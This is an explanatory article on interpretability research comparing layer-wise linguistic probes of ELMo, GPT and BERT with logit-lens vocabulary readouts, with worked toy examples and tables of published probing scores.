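# Layer-wise linguistic probing of ELMo and BERT versus vocabulary-space readouts

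## Two questions to ask of a hidden layer

A neural language model turns text into word predictions through a series of layers. Between the first layer and the last, each word is represented by a list of numbers that nobody designed or can read directly. Layer-wise probing and vocabulary-space readouts are two methods for finding out what those numbers contain. In probing, a researcher trains a small, separate classifier on the numbers from one layer and checks whether it can recover a known property of the text, such as which words are verbs. In a vocabulary-space readout, the researcher feeds the same numbers directly into the model's final step, which produces word predictions.

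Probing became prominent in 2018 and 2019 through work on ELMo and BERT, two models that set new records on many language tasks at the time. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported the best-known finding, that grammatical and then semantic information appeared in BERT's successive layers in roughly the order in which older language software had computed it. Readouts followed in 2020 with the logit lens, which applies a model's final normalisation and output matrix, unchanged, to an intermediate layer. Both methods produce statements about what "layer 8" contains, but these statements need not be about the same thing, as a little arithmetic shows.

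### From tokens to probabilities

Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can predict. BERT's has 30,000 entries, and GPT-2, the left-to-right model on which the logit lens was first tried, has 50,257. Each token starts as a vector that doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so *bank* has the same starting vector in "river bank" and "bank loan". By convention this is layer 0. Every later layer computes a new vector for every token, and these vectors can depend on the rest of the sentence. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 130 hidden states, counting layer 0, each made up of 768 numbers.

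GPT-2 and BERT are transformers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions, then a feed-forward step processes each position separately. ELMo is an LSTM, an older design that processes the sentence one token at a time and updates a memory at each step.

Transformer layers add to the hidden state they receive and pass on the sum. This is a residual connection. If h₀ is the starting vector and F₁, F₂ and so on are the computations of the successive layers, then, leaving normalisation between the layers aside, a 12-layer model ends with

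h₁₂ = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₁) + … + F₁₂(h₁₁).

An early layer's contribution therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. All layers add to the same set of coordinates, which is the main reason to hope that an output step built for h₁₂ might also work on h₆. This description fits some models better than others. Transformers also normalise their vectors by subtracting the mean of the coordinates, dividing by their standard deviation and applying a learned scale and shift. BERT, like the original transformer, does this after each addition, which rescales the running sum. GPT-2 normalises only the copy that enters each block, and then the final sum. ELMo has a single residual connection, between its two LSTM layers.

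The last step turns a hidden state into a prediction. The output matrix W has one row per vocabulary item. Multiplying a row by the final hidden state, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products gives that item's score, its logit. (Some models also add a constant for each item.) The softmax function then converts all the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over every item u in the vocabulary.

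Only differences between logits matter here. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability where it was.

### Which word the output concerns

The three models differ in what they are trained to predict and in the position at which they predict it. GPT-2 has the simplest arrangement. It learns the probability of each token given the tokens before it (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*), so its final hidden state at token i is used to predict token i+1.

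In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained two LSTMs with a shared softmax layer, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left. The ELMo vector for token i concatenates their hidden states, so half of it comes from a network trained to predict the token after i and half from a network trained to predict the token before i.

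BERT is a masked language model: it learns to recover hidden words from the text on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, chose 15% of token positions at random for prediction. At 80% of the chosen positions they put a special mask token in place of the original, at 10% they put a random token, and at 10% they left the original where it was. The final hidden state at each chosen position i then has to yield the original token i. Out of every 1,000 tokens, about 120 are masked, 15 are swapped for something random, 15 are untouched but still count, and the remaining 850 contribute no word prediction at all. (A second objective, judging whether one sentence really followed another, uses a special token at the start of the input.)

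| Model | Layers above layer 0 | Size of hidden state | Word predicted at token i | Text available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, forward half | 2 | 512 | i+1 | up to token i |
| ELMo, backward half | 2 | 512 | i−1 | from token i on |
| GPT-2, largest | 48 | 1,600 | i+1 | up to token i |
| BERT-base / BERT-large | 12 / 24 | 768 / 1,024 | original token i, at chosen positions only | both sides |

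A probe at token i, by contrast, is usually trained to predict a label for token i itself. In the sentence "The old dog slept", a part-of-speech probe on the hidden state at *old* should return "adjective". A readout from GPT-2 there should list words that could follow *old*, such as *dog* or *man*. If *old* is masked, a readout from BERT should list words that could fill the gap, such as *big* or *brown*. Nouns in the GPT-2 readout would not be evidence that the model had misclassified *old* as a noun. BERT adds a further complication, because probing studies normally use sentences with nothing masked, whereas in training it had to predict a token left unchanged in the input at only about 1.5% of positions.

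The training target also affects the intermediate layers. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained transformers with the same architecture and data but different objectives, then estimated how much information each layer's hidden state retained about the input token at that position. This information decreased from layer to layer in the left-to-right model. In the masked model it decreased and then recovered in the top two layers, where the network has to produce that token's identity. Such estimates are hard to make reliably for vectors of 512 numbers (the method sorts them into 10,000 clusters and treats each cluster as one value), but a separate measure of how much the vectors change between layers was consistent with the same account. If this account is right, a probe for properties of the current word may well do worse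 near the top of a left-to-right model simply because those layers have shifted to predicting the next word.

### The labels that probes are trained on

Most of the labels come from the classical natural language processing (NLP) pipeline, a sequence of steps in which each program worked on the output of the one before. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) turned these steps into a common set of classification tasks, and later studies largely kept its definitions.

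- **Part-of-speech tagging** gives each token its word class. In "Dogs bark", *dogs* is a noun and *bark* a verb.
- **Parsing** recovers grammatical structure, in either of two forms. In "The old dog slept", constituent labelling marks *the old dog* as a noun phrase, while dependency labelling marks *dog* as the subject of *slept*.
- **Named entity labelling** gives the type of thing a name refers to. In "Disney hired her", *Disney* is an organisation, although the same string can also name a person.
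- **Semantic role labelling** records who did what to whom. In "The window broke", *the window* is the grammatical subject but has the role of the thing affected.
- **Coreference** links expressions that refer to the same thing. In "Ann dropped the cup and it broke", *it* is the cup.

The probing studies also include two tasks from outside the traditional sequence. Semantic proto-role labelling breaks roles into finer attributes, such as whether Mary was aware of what she was doing in "Mary pushed John". Relation classification identifies the real-world relation between two things. For example, in "Mary is walking to work", *work* is Mary's destination.

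ELMo, GPT-2 and BERT are trained without any of these labels. Human annotators supplied them in collections such as OntoNotes 5.0, and a linguist who held a different theory would have defined some of the categories differently.

### Where the weights come from

The general scheme for probing, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets it out, has a model f that is already trained, a hidden state h from one of its layers, and a second, much smaller model g that maps h to a label. In the simplest case g is linear. It has a matrix A with one row per label and a vector of constants c, and it computes

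softmax(Ah + c).

The researcher collects many pairs of a hidden state and its correct label, adjusts A and c until the correct labels get high probability, and then measures accuracy on pairs held back from training. The weights of f stay frozen, so adjusting A and c does not change the hidden states.

A vocabulary-space readout in its plainest form computes

softmax(Wh),

where W is the output matrix the model already has. The two formulas are nearly identical, and what separates the methods is the origin of the matrix. Training on word prediction fixed W before anyone thought of reading layer 8 with it. The researcher picks A afterwards, for this layer and this set of labels, and picks a fresh one for the next layer.

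A probe tests whether someone can recover a given label from a hidden state. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a readout as showing what the model would predict if it had to make its prediction at that layer. A readout needs no annotated data, but it produces only tokens. No token means "subject of the verb", so anyone who wants grammatical information from a readout has to infer it from the top-ranked tokens.

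Some probes are more like the readout than others. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They applied it to image classification networks and used each network's own output categories as labels. They found that these categories became easier to separate with each deeper layer, and attributed this to the network being trained to separate them at the last layer. BERT's training does not require part-of-speech accuracy to rise towards the last layer, so it can peak at any layer.

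A good probe score shows that the information is available, but not that later layers use it, a limit that Tenney and colleagues state for their own BERT results. A good readout shows that the information already lies along directions the output step uses. For that reason, *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) treats a good readout as the more informative result, but adds that a poor readout does not rule out recovering the answer by other means. This view seems fair as long as the answer is a token.

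### A layer with three numbers

Suppose a left-to-right model has hidden states of three numbers and a vocabulary of three words, with these rows in its output matrix:

- *runs*: (0, 2, 0)
- *sleeps*: (0, 0, 2)
- *the*: (0, −1, −1)

This model has no normalisation step, to keep the sums short. Let the hidden state at *dog* be (1, 1, 0) and the hidden state at *Mary* be (−1, 1, 0). For *dog*, the logit of *runs* is 0×1 + 2×1 + 0×0 = 2, and the same calculation gives 0 for *sleeps* and −1 for *the*. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The logits and probabilities for *Mary* are the same, because every row of the matrix starts with a zero. The two hidden states therefore can't be distinguished by the readout, which gives *runs* as the most likely word for both.

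Now suppose the label distinguishes common nouns from proper names. A probe with the weights (1, 0, 0) gives *dog* a score of 1 and *Mary* a score of −1, and if the other nouns and names follow the same pattern, it makes no mistakes. Training would find such weights easily because the two states differ only in the first coordinate. The distinction is present in the layer but has no effect on the word the model would predict from that layer.

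The methods can also disagree about the model's prediction. The state (0, 1, 0) again gives logits of 2, 0 and −1. Suppose that an earlier layer of the same model stores every state with the first two coordinates exchanged, and that the next layer exchanges them back. The earlier state is then (1, 0, 0). All three of its logits are zero, so the readout gives each word a probability of one third, even though the exchange has lost no information. A probe trained on enough of these exchanged states, with the model's eventual predictions as labels, could learn the old rows with their first two entries exchanged, which are (2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, −1). It would then return 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, as before.

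This is the simplest case of a general property of linear networks, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. An inner layer can be rotated without changing the output if the next set of weights undoes the rotation. Residual connections make a complete change of coordinates unlikely in a real transformer, since each layer adds to what is already there. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that hidden states drift with depth, so the same feature may take a different form at different layers.

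The toy matrix is an extreme case, because the first coordinate has no effect on any of its scores. A real matrix has tens of thousands of rows, so a difference that doesn't change the top word may still change the scores of words further down. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured something close to this in models that take both images and text. They showed a model a scene and asked, for example, whether it contained a blue sphere. Probes on the best hidden layer recovered almost every property of the scene, including properties of objects not mentioned in the question. Probes given only the two highest final logits, in effect those for "yes" and "no", recovered mainly what could change the answer, such as noise added to the image. Probes given more of the logits also recovered the sphere's size and material. A readout is usually displayed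 as a grid with only the most probable token in each cell, which leaves out all of those lower scores.

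## The first layer-by-layer probes of ELMo, 2018

### Probes before ELMo

Belinkov traces probing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. In 2016, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* introduced the term "probe", compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, and suggested training them to predict labels other than the network's own output categories.

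Machine translation was the first large testing ground for linguistic probes. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained translation systems that processed the source sentence with two LSTM layers, then trained a part-of-speech probe on each layer. For French, accuracy was 92.1% on the starting vectors, 95.1% on layer 1 and 94.6% on layer 2. Yet two-layer systems translated better than one-layer systems, so the second layer had to be contributing something, which the researchers guessed was word meaning.

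A follow-up, *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018), tested that guess using four-layer systems and a set of semantic tags. In "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book", *herself* has the same part of speech but a different semantic tag, because the second use is only for emphasis. Semantic tagging was most accurate at layer 4 for four of the five target languages, by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points over layer 1. Part-of-speech tagging was most accurate at layer 1 for three of the five. The idea that lower layers represent syntax and higher layers represent semantics therefore predates ELMo, and it was based on small differences in accuracy from the start.

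The 2017 paper also made an early comparison between what a state encodes and what it helps predict. In the decoder of an English–German translation system, a probe recovered the current word's part of speech 94.3% of the time but the next word's only 53.6% of the time, even though the state helps predict the next word. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that the output step does most of the predicting. This is a little hard to accept, because a probe with a hidden layer should be able to approximate much of what an output matrix does.

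Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, used finer labels. For each word, they predicted its part of speech and the labels of the three phrases directly above it in the parse tree (its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent). In a network trained for semantic role labelling, accuracy on these four labels peaked at layers 1, 2, 3 and 3. In their four-layer language model, the network most similar to ELMo, accuracy on all four peaked at layer 2. From layer 1 to layer 2, accuracy rose more for the higher labels, by 17 points for great-grandparents and under 3 for parts of speech, though part-of-speech accuracy was already 91% and had less room to rise.

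### The scalar mix

Earlier systems that borrowed vectors from a pretrained network usually took only its last layer. If the layers specialise, that throws information away. The first ELMo paper cited the translation results on this point, along with work showing that networks trained on several tasks do better when the simpler grammatical tasks supervise the lower layers. Peters and colleagues therefore gave the task model every layer and let it learn how much of each to use. For a token with hidden states h₀, h₁ and h₂, the ELMo vector is

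ELMo = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂), with s = softmax(w).

The scalar mix combines ELMo's three layers in a weighted sum, which would have more terms for a deeper model. A softmax over three numbers, w, gives the layer weights, and a factor γ scales the sum. Both w and γ are trained with the task model, separately for each task, while ELMo's own weights stay frozen. If w is (0, 0, 0), each layer gets a weight of one third. If training moves w to (0, 1, 0), the weights become roughly 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. AllenNLP, a widely used software library, computes the mix in a module called *scalar_mix*.

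The factor γ corrects for differences in scale between ELMo's vectors and the task model's own. Without γ, training on semantic role labelling failed completely when the task model used only ELMo's last layer. Training also included a penalty on large values of w, with a strength λ. A strong penalty keeps w near zero, which makes the mix almost a plain average of the layers.

On SQuAD, a question-answering test, the system scored 80.8 without ELMo, 84.7 with the last layer alone, 85.0 with a near-average of all the layers, and 85.2 with weights that were freer to vary. Most of the gain came from adding the last layer, and using all the layers added at most another 0.5 points. Where the ELMo vectors entered the task model, the learned weights favoured layer 1, most strongly for question answering and coreference.

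### Testing ELMo's two layers separately

Peters and colleagues tested each layer of ELMo separately to find out what it contributed. For part-of-speech tagging, they trained a linear classifier on each layer, using Wall Street Journal text. For word-sense disambiguation, choosing which meaning of a word applies in context, they used a method that required no trained classifier. They averaged the hidden states of all the examples of each sense in an annotated corpus, then gave each test word the sense with the nearest average. For example, the hidden state at *play* in "a successful play" should be closer to the average for theatrical plays than to the average for plays in baseball.

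| Vectors | Part-of-speech accuracy, layer 1 / layer 2 | Word-sense F1, layer 1 / layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 97.3 / 96.8 | 67.4 / 69.0 |
| CoVe | 93.3 / 92.8 | 59.4 / 64.7 |

(F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall, the share of all right answers that the system gives.) CoVe, an earlier set of vectors from a translation system, showed the same crossover at lower scores. Always choosing the first sense listed in WordNet, a dictionary database, scored 65.9, which ELMo's layers beat by 1.5 and 3.1 points.

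The part-of-speech probe makes about 27 errors per thousand words at layer 1 and 32 at layer 2. Nearly all of the information is available at both layers, and "syntax below, semantics above" describes only which layer is slightly better. Two layers are also too few to distinguish a gradual progression from a difference between the last layer and the one before it.

### Four language models, from 2 to 16 layers

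The follow-up paper, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), compared the original 2-layer LSTM with a 4-layer LSTM, a 6-layer transformer and a 16-layer gated convolutional network (CNN). A convolutional layer computes each position's vector from a short window of nearby positions, so stacking more layers lets the network use a wider span of text. The gates control how much of each result passes on. All four networks were bidirectional in the same way as ELMo.

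The four models were meant to be about equally skilled, so that any differences between them would come from the architecture. The measure of skill was perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct words higher probability. A perplexity of 40 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 40 equally likely words. The models' perplexities ranged from 37.5 to 44.5 on the same news corpus. Their depths differed widely, so a layer number in one model has no direct counterpart in another.

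Three tests produced the layer-by-layer results, reported for the three deeper models.

**Part of speech.** This was the same linear probe as before.

A constituent covers several words, so the probe needed a vector for a whole span. If a and b are the hidden states at the span's first and last tokens, this vector was the concatenation of a, b, their coordinate-by-coordinate product and their difference a − b. A linear classifier labelled every possible span in the sentence independently, and a further step resolved conflicts between overlapping spans to give a valid tree. The best layers reached an F1 of about 80, while the same procedure with GloVe, a standard set of static vectors, reached 18.1.

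**Coreference.** This probe involved no training. It used 904 sentences containing a third-person pronoun and the expression it referred to. Among the earlier nouns that matched the pronoun in number, the probe chose the one whose hidden state was most similar to the pronoun's. It first subtracted the average vector of the smallest multi-word phrase around the pronoun from the pronoun's vector, because nearby syntax otherwise dominated the similarities. Choosing the first noun that matched in number would have been right 47% of the time, and a dedicated coreference system was right 64% of the time.

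| Model | Perplexity | Best layer for part of speech | Best layer for constituents | Best layer for coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2 layers | 39.7 | 1 (from the first paper) | – | – |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 37.5 | 1 (97.4%) | 1 (F1 80.8) | 4 (52.0%) |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 40.7 | 2 (97.4%) | 4 (F1 79.2) | 4 (56.7%) |
| Gated CNN, 16 layers | 44.5 | 3 (97.2%) | 9 (F1 78.6) | 12 (52.4%) |

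### From morphology to longer-range semantics

The paper's best-known claim is that these models encode morphology at layer 0, local syntax in the lower layers, and longer-range semantics, such as coreference, in the upper layers. The evidence is different for each part of this claim.

The evidence on morphology came from word analogies. Some are grammatical (*bird* is to *birds* as *goat* is to *goats*) and others depend on knowledge of the world (*Athens* is to *Greece* as *Oslo* is to *Norway*). GloVe solved 78% of the grammatical analogies and 79% of the world-knowledge ones. Layer 0 of the 4-layer LSTM solved 74% and 12%, much like a crude vector built only from a word's letter sequences, which solved 72% and 0.5%. It is unsurprising that layer 0 favors word form, since the language models all compute it from a word's characters, without context. But the transformer's layer 0 solved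 49% of the world-knowledge analogies, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's description of this layer as "exclusively morphological".

Peters and colleagues worked out the rest of the order by comparing each task's best layer. In every model, the best layer for constituents was at or above the best layer for part of speech and at or below the best layer for coreference. Part of speech and constituents tie at layer 1 in the LSTM, and constituents and coreference tie at layer 4 in the transformer. Only the CNN has a different best layer for each task, and its constituent and coreference scores are nearly flat around their peaks, with layer 11 within 0.3 points of the best score on both. With 904 sentences, the sampling error on a coreference score is about 1.7 points, so the exact position of the coreference peak means little.

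The evidence is stronger for the broader trend, in which the upper layers seem to gain longer-range information while losing very little local information. Coreference accuracy rose from 41.5% at the CNN's first layer to over 50% in most of its upper layers, and the first two layers of the LSTM did no better than the first-noun rule. Part-of-speech accuracy varied by less than one point across the layers of each model. A plot of similarities within one sentence also showed the verbs grouping together at the top of the LSTM, which the paper interprets as a sign of part-of-speech information there.

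This result also differs from the first paper's, where the coreference system gave most of its weight to ELMo's layer 1. The two results are compatible, because that system had its own LSTM layers and could derive long-range relations from local information. A scalar mix shows which layers are useful to a particular model built on top. Similarity, by contrast, only detects coreference that makes two vectors point in similar directions, so a trained probe might have found it in a lower layer. A fairer comparison of depths would have used the same kind of test for all three properties.

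In 2019, Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported a more detailed version of this order in BERT. The same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues interpreted the upper layers as specialised for word prediction rather than as more semantic.

### How much of the order comes from training

An untrained network has learned nothing about language, so any pattern across its layers must come from its architecture. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, ran part-of-speech probes on a two-layer LSTM with random weights. Layer 1 scored 93.7% and layer 2 90.5%, a gap in the same direction as ELMo's but much larger. In their trained bidirectional models, the two layers were about equal, at 96.7% and 96.9%. Their probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, while the ELMo probe was linear, which may partly explain why they didn't reproduce ELMo's small advantage for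 layer 1.

They then trained probes to identify the words at various distances from a token. Layer 1 was better for immediate neighbours, and layer 2 was generally better for words further away, especially in the untrained network. Tasks that need wider context could therefore favour upper layers regardless of what a model has learned. This is a plausible explanation for LSTMs and for the CNN, whose window widens with every layer. It works less well for the transformer, because attention can reach any earlier token from layer 1, yet probe accuracy still peaked in a higher layer for constituents than for part of speech.

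Training still clearly added linguistic information. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's labelled data to 1%, accuracy on layer 1 of the untrained network fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% from giving each word its most frequent tag. The best trained model still reached 94.8%. Their control raises doubts about how much the position of a peak shows about learning. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* can't resolve those doubts because it includes no untrained version of its models.

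### Whether the models use the information

Peters and colleagues conclude that the lower layers specialise in local syntax, "allowing the higher layers to model longer range relationships". This means that later computation depends on earlier results, which the experiments didn't test. Each score came from a single layer, and nobody altered the syntactic information in layer 1 to see whether coreference at layer 4 got worse. The scores would be the same if the upper layers worked out coreference without using phrase structure.

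In the same year, Giulianelli and colleagues came closer to testing whether a language model uses the information a probe finds. As Belinkov recounts, they trained a probe to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then used the probe's gradients to adjust the model's hidden states as it processed a sentence. The adjustment had little effect on ordinary text but improved the model's predictions on sentences designed to test agreement. This is evidence that the model's output depended on the information the probe had found, at least for verb number. Neither ELMo paper includes an intervention of this kind.

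## Edge probing of ELMo, GPT and BERT, 2019

The 2018 studies of ELMo used a different kind of test for each property, which made the scores hard to compare. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney and colleagues used the same kind of classifier for every property. They split each sentence's annotation into separate labelled items, each attached to one or two spans of text. If the annotation is drawn as a graph, an item that connects two spans is an edge, which is why the method is called edge probing.

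They applied the method to CoVe, ELMo, BERT and GPT, the 12-layer left-to-right transformer that preceded GPT-2. Comparisons this broad are rarer than the size of the literature suggests. According to *Holmes*, a later probing benchmark, earlier studies covered over 200 tasks and 150 language models, but only three of those models had results on more than a fifth of the tasks.

### From a sentence to a role label

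The paper illustrates the method with "I eat strawberry ice cream". The annotation marks *eat* as the predicate and *strawberry ice cream* as its argument. The correct label is A1, the role of the thing acted on. (A0 is the role of whoever acts.) The probe predicts the label from the sentence in four steps.

1. The frozen model processes the whole sentence and produces a vector e for each token. For ELMo, e is the scalar mix of its three layers and has 1,024 numbers.
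2. A learned projection, Be + b, reduces each vector to 256 numbers. The predicate and the argument have separate projections, so the probe can extract different information from each.
3. Attention pooling combines the vectors in a span into one. Each token gets a score from a learned set of weights, softmax converts the scores into shares, and the span's vector is the sum of the token vectors weighted by those shares. If *strawberry*, *ice* and *cream* score 0, 0 and 2, their shares are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. *Eat* is the only token in its span, so its share is 1.
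4. The two span vectors, joined end to end, go into a small two-layer network. Its output is a score x for each of the 66 role labels, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), turns each score into a probability.

Training pushes the probability of A1 towards 1 and the probabilities of the other 65 labels towards 0. It adjusts the projections, the pooling weights, the small network and the weights of the scalar mix, but does not change the rest of the language model.

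The probe ends in sigmoids rather than a softmax, so each label is a separate yes-or-no decision and the probabilities don't have to sum to one. This is necessary for semantic proto-roles, because the subject of a verb can both be aware of the event and still exist afterwards. It also lets the researchers score any group of labels separately.

The score is F1, pooled over all the yes-or-no decisions in a test set. If the test set has 100 correct labels and the probe outputs 95 labels, 90 of them correct, precision is 94.7%, recall is 90% and F1 is 92.3.

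Later studies often simplified the pooling. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) represented each span by its first token alone, which in this example would be *strawberry*. Scores from different edge-probing studies are therefore not always comparable, even on the same dataset.

### Keeping the classifier inside the spans

The classifier receives only the vectors inside the marked spans. In "Mary pushed John", John is the one pushed, while in "John pushed Mary" he is the one pushing. If *pushed* and *John* are marked in both, a classifier with access to the whole sentence could learn to tell the two roles apart from word order, even if the language model had supplied only a list of words. A classifier given just the two marked vectors can do so only if the language model has already added information about the rest of the sentence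 to them.

The information the model adds to the vectors need not be the role itself. GPT and BERT include a token's position in its starting vector, so a classifier could conceivably learn that an argument placed before its verb is usually the agent. Restricting the classifier to the two vectors guarantees that the information comes from them, but the classifier may still partly infer the role from that information.

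Restricting the classifier also helps locate the information. Many earlier probes used one vector for a whole sentence. Tenney and colleagues point out that a good score on such a probe could come from information in the phrase of interest or from clues scattered across the other words.

### Eight tasks and ten datasets

The suite has eight types of task, two of which use two datasets each. Five of the ten datasets come from OntoNotes 5.0.

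| Task | Marked spans | Source | Labels | Training items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | one token | OntoNotes | 48 | 2.1 million |
| Constituents | one phrase | OntoNotes | 30 | 1.9 million |
| Dependencies | a token and its head | English Web Treebank | 49 | 204,000 |
| Named entities | one name | OntoNotes | 18 | 128,000 |
| Semantic roles | predicate and argument | OntoNotes | 66 | 599,000 |
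| Coreference | two mentions | OntoNotes | 2 | 248,000 |
| Winograd coreference | two mentions | Definite Pronoun Resolution | 2 | 1,800 |
| Proto-roles, SPR1 | predicate and argument | Penn Treebank | 18 | 7,600 |
| Proto-roles, SPR2 | predicate and argument | English Web Treebank | 20 | 4,900 |
| Relations | two mentions | SemEval 2010 Task 8 | 19 | 6,900 |

OntoNotes lists only mentions that do corefer, so the researchers created the negative examples by pairing all the other mentions. They added the Winograd set because grammar alone can't determine what its pronouns refer to. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", *they* could grammatically refer to the characters or the audiences, so a reader has to consider which group would want people to be happy. Correct and incorrect pairs are equally common in this set, so guessing gets about half of them right.

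### The scores

A word's identity is a strong clue to its label, even without context. For example, *Disney* is usually an organisation and *the* is always a determiner. Tenney and colleagues therefore trained each probe a second time on context-free vectors: layer 0 for ELMo, the starting vectors for GPT and BERT, and GloVe for CoVe. The difference between the two scores measures what the model gains from context.

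| Task | CoVe | ELMo, layer 0 only | ELMo | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.0 | 90.4 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 81.6 | 69.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 83.6 | 80.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | 90.3 | 92.0 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | 80.4 | 74.1 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 92.3 |
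| Coreference | 79.2 | 75.3 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 90.2 | 91.4 |
| Winograd coreference | 54.3 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 54.9 | 61.4 |
| Proto-roles, SPR1 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles, SPR2 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Relations | 60.6 | 55.7 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| Average | 78.1 | 75.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 87.3 |

The GPT and BERT scores here use the scalar mix. On average, ELMo and GPT score 6.3 points higher than CoVe. For ELMo, the whole of that lead is already present before any context comes in, since its layer 0 averages 75.4 and CoVe's GloVe vectors average 69.1. Context then adds about 9 points to each. (The same number of points is a larger achievement from a higher start. It removes about 37% of the remaining errors for ELMo and 29% for CoVe.)

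BERT-large averages 2.9 points more than ELMo in the results table, although the paper's text gives 2.7. The largest reliable improvement is on OntoNotes coreference, where a gain of 7.4 points removes more than 40% of ELMo's errors. The gain on Winograd coreference is 7.8 points, but the 95% confidence interval for BERT-large on that test is about ±6, with some runs in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s. This noise affects the comparison between the two BERT models even more, because BERT-large leads BERT-base by only 1 point on average and well over half of that lead comes from the Winograd set.

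The models also differ in architecture, training objective and training text, so the table can't show which of these produced a given advantage. GPT's original training text was novels, while most of the test sentences came from news and the web. To test whether this mattered, Tenney and colleagues retrained GPT on ELMo's news corpus, and its average score rose by only 0.15 points.

### Random weights and neighbouring words

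ELMo's gain from context could come partly from its architecture, as Zhang and Bowman's results for untrained LSTMs suggested. To measure this, Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's trained layer 0 and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices. A square orthonormal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so it transmits information but contains nothing learned about language. The randomised ELMo did clearly better than layer 0 alone, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's improvement, so the architecture accounted for less than 3 of the 9 points.

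A further baseline tested how much of the gain requires distant words. It replaced the probe's projection with a small convolution that combined each word's context-free vector with those of one or two neighbours on each side, deliberately letting the probe use words just outside the spans. The convolution closed 72% of the gap between layer 0 and full ELMo with one neighbour on each side, and 79% with two.

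These percentages show that a few nearby words are enough to determine most of the labels in these tasks. The convolution learned which neighbouring words matter for each tag directly from the labels, sometimes from two million of them, whereas ELMo learned from unlabelled text. On constituents, the wider convolution matched ELMo, and Tenney and colleagues concluded that most of the constituent information in ELMo is local. That is plausible, but two probes can get the same score from different information.

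The change in scores with distance is more direct evidence of long-range information. In dependency labelling, ELMo's F1 was only 7 points lower for words with eight tokens between them than for adjacent words. The scores of the convolutions and the randomised ELMo fell much faster. The convolutions were also further behind ELMo on coreference and proto-roles than on the syntactic tasks, which suggests that ELMo's smaller gains on coreference and proto-roles come largely from distant words.

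### Larger gains for syntax than for semantics

The paper's main conclusion is that context improves syntactic labelling more than semantic labelling. For ELMo, the gains over layer 0 are 15.4 points for constituents and 13.6 for dependencies, but 8.7 for coreference, 4.7 and 1.0 for the two proto-role sets, and −0.8 for Winograd coreference. Part-of-speech tagging gains only 6.3 points because the word alone already predicts its tag well, but that gain removes 66% of layer 0's errors.

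Semantic role labelling offers the best-controlled comparison. Core roles, such as the agent and the thing acted on, are closely tied to grammatical positions like subject and object. Non-core roles, such as purpose and cause, depend more on meaning. The two groups come from the same sentences and have almost the same score at layer 0, 73.6 and 75.4. Context adds 19.0 points to the core roles and 8.8 to the others. (There are also more than twice as many training items for core roles, spread over fewer labels, which may account for some of the difference.)

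Relation classification is a semantic task but has the largest gain, 22.1 points, which seems to contradict the pattern. Tenney and colleagues suspected that many relations can be identified from a keyword. "Caused", for instance, strongly suggests a cause-and-effect relation wherever it appears in the sentence. They gave the context-free probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, and this alone captured more than 70% of ELMo's gain. The list helped much less on most of the other tasks.

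The conclusion fits ELMo better than it fits BERT. The paper uses coreference as its example of a semantic task with a small gain, and its first version appeared before BERT's release. For BERT-large, context adds 15.7 points on OntoNotes coreference and 18.0 on constituents, removing about 65% and 58% of the errors, respectively. Proto-roles and Winograd coreference still lag. Their datasets are also among the smallest, so the probe may have had too few examples, although relation classification shows a large gain with only about 7,000.

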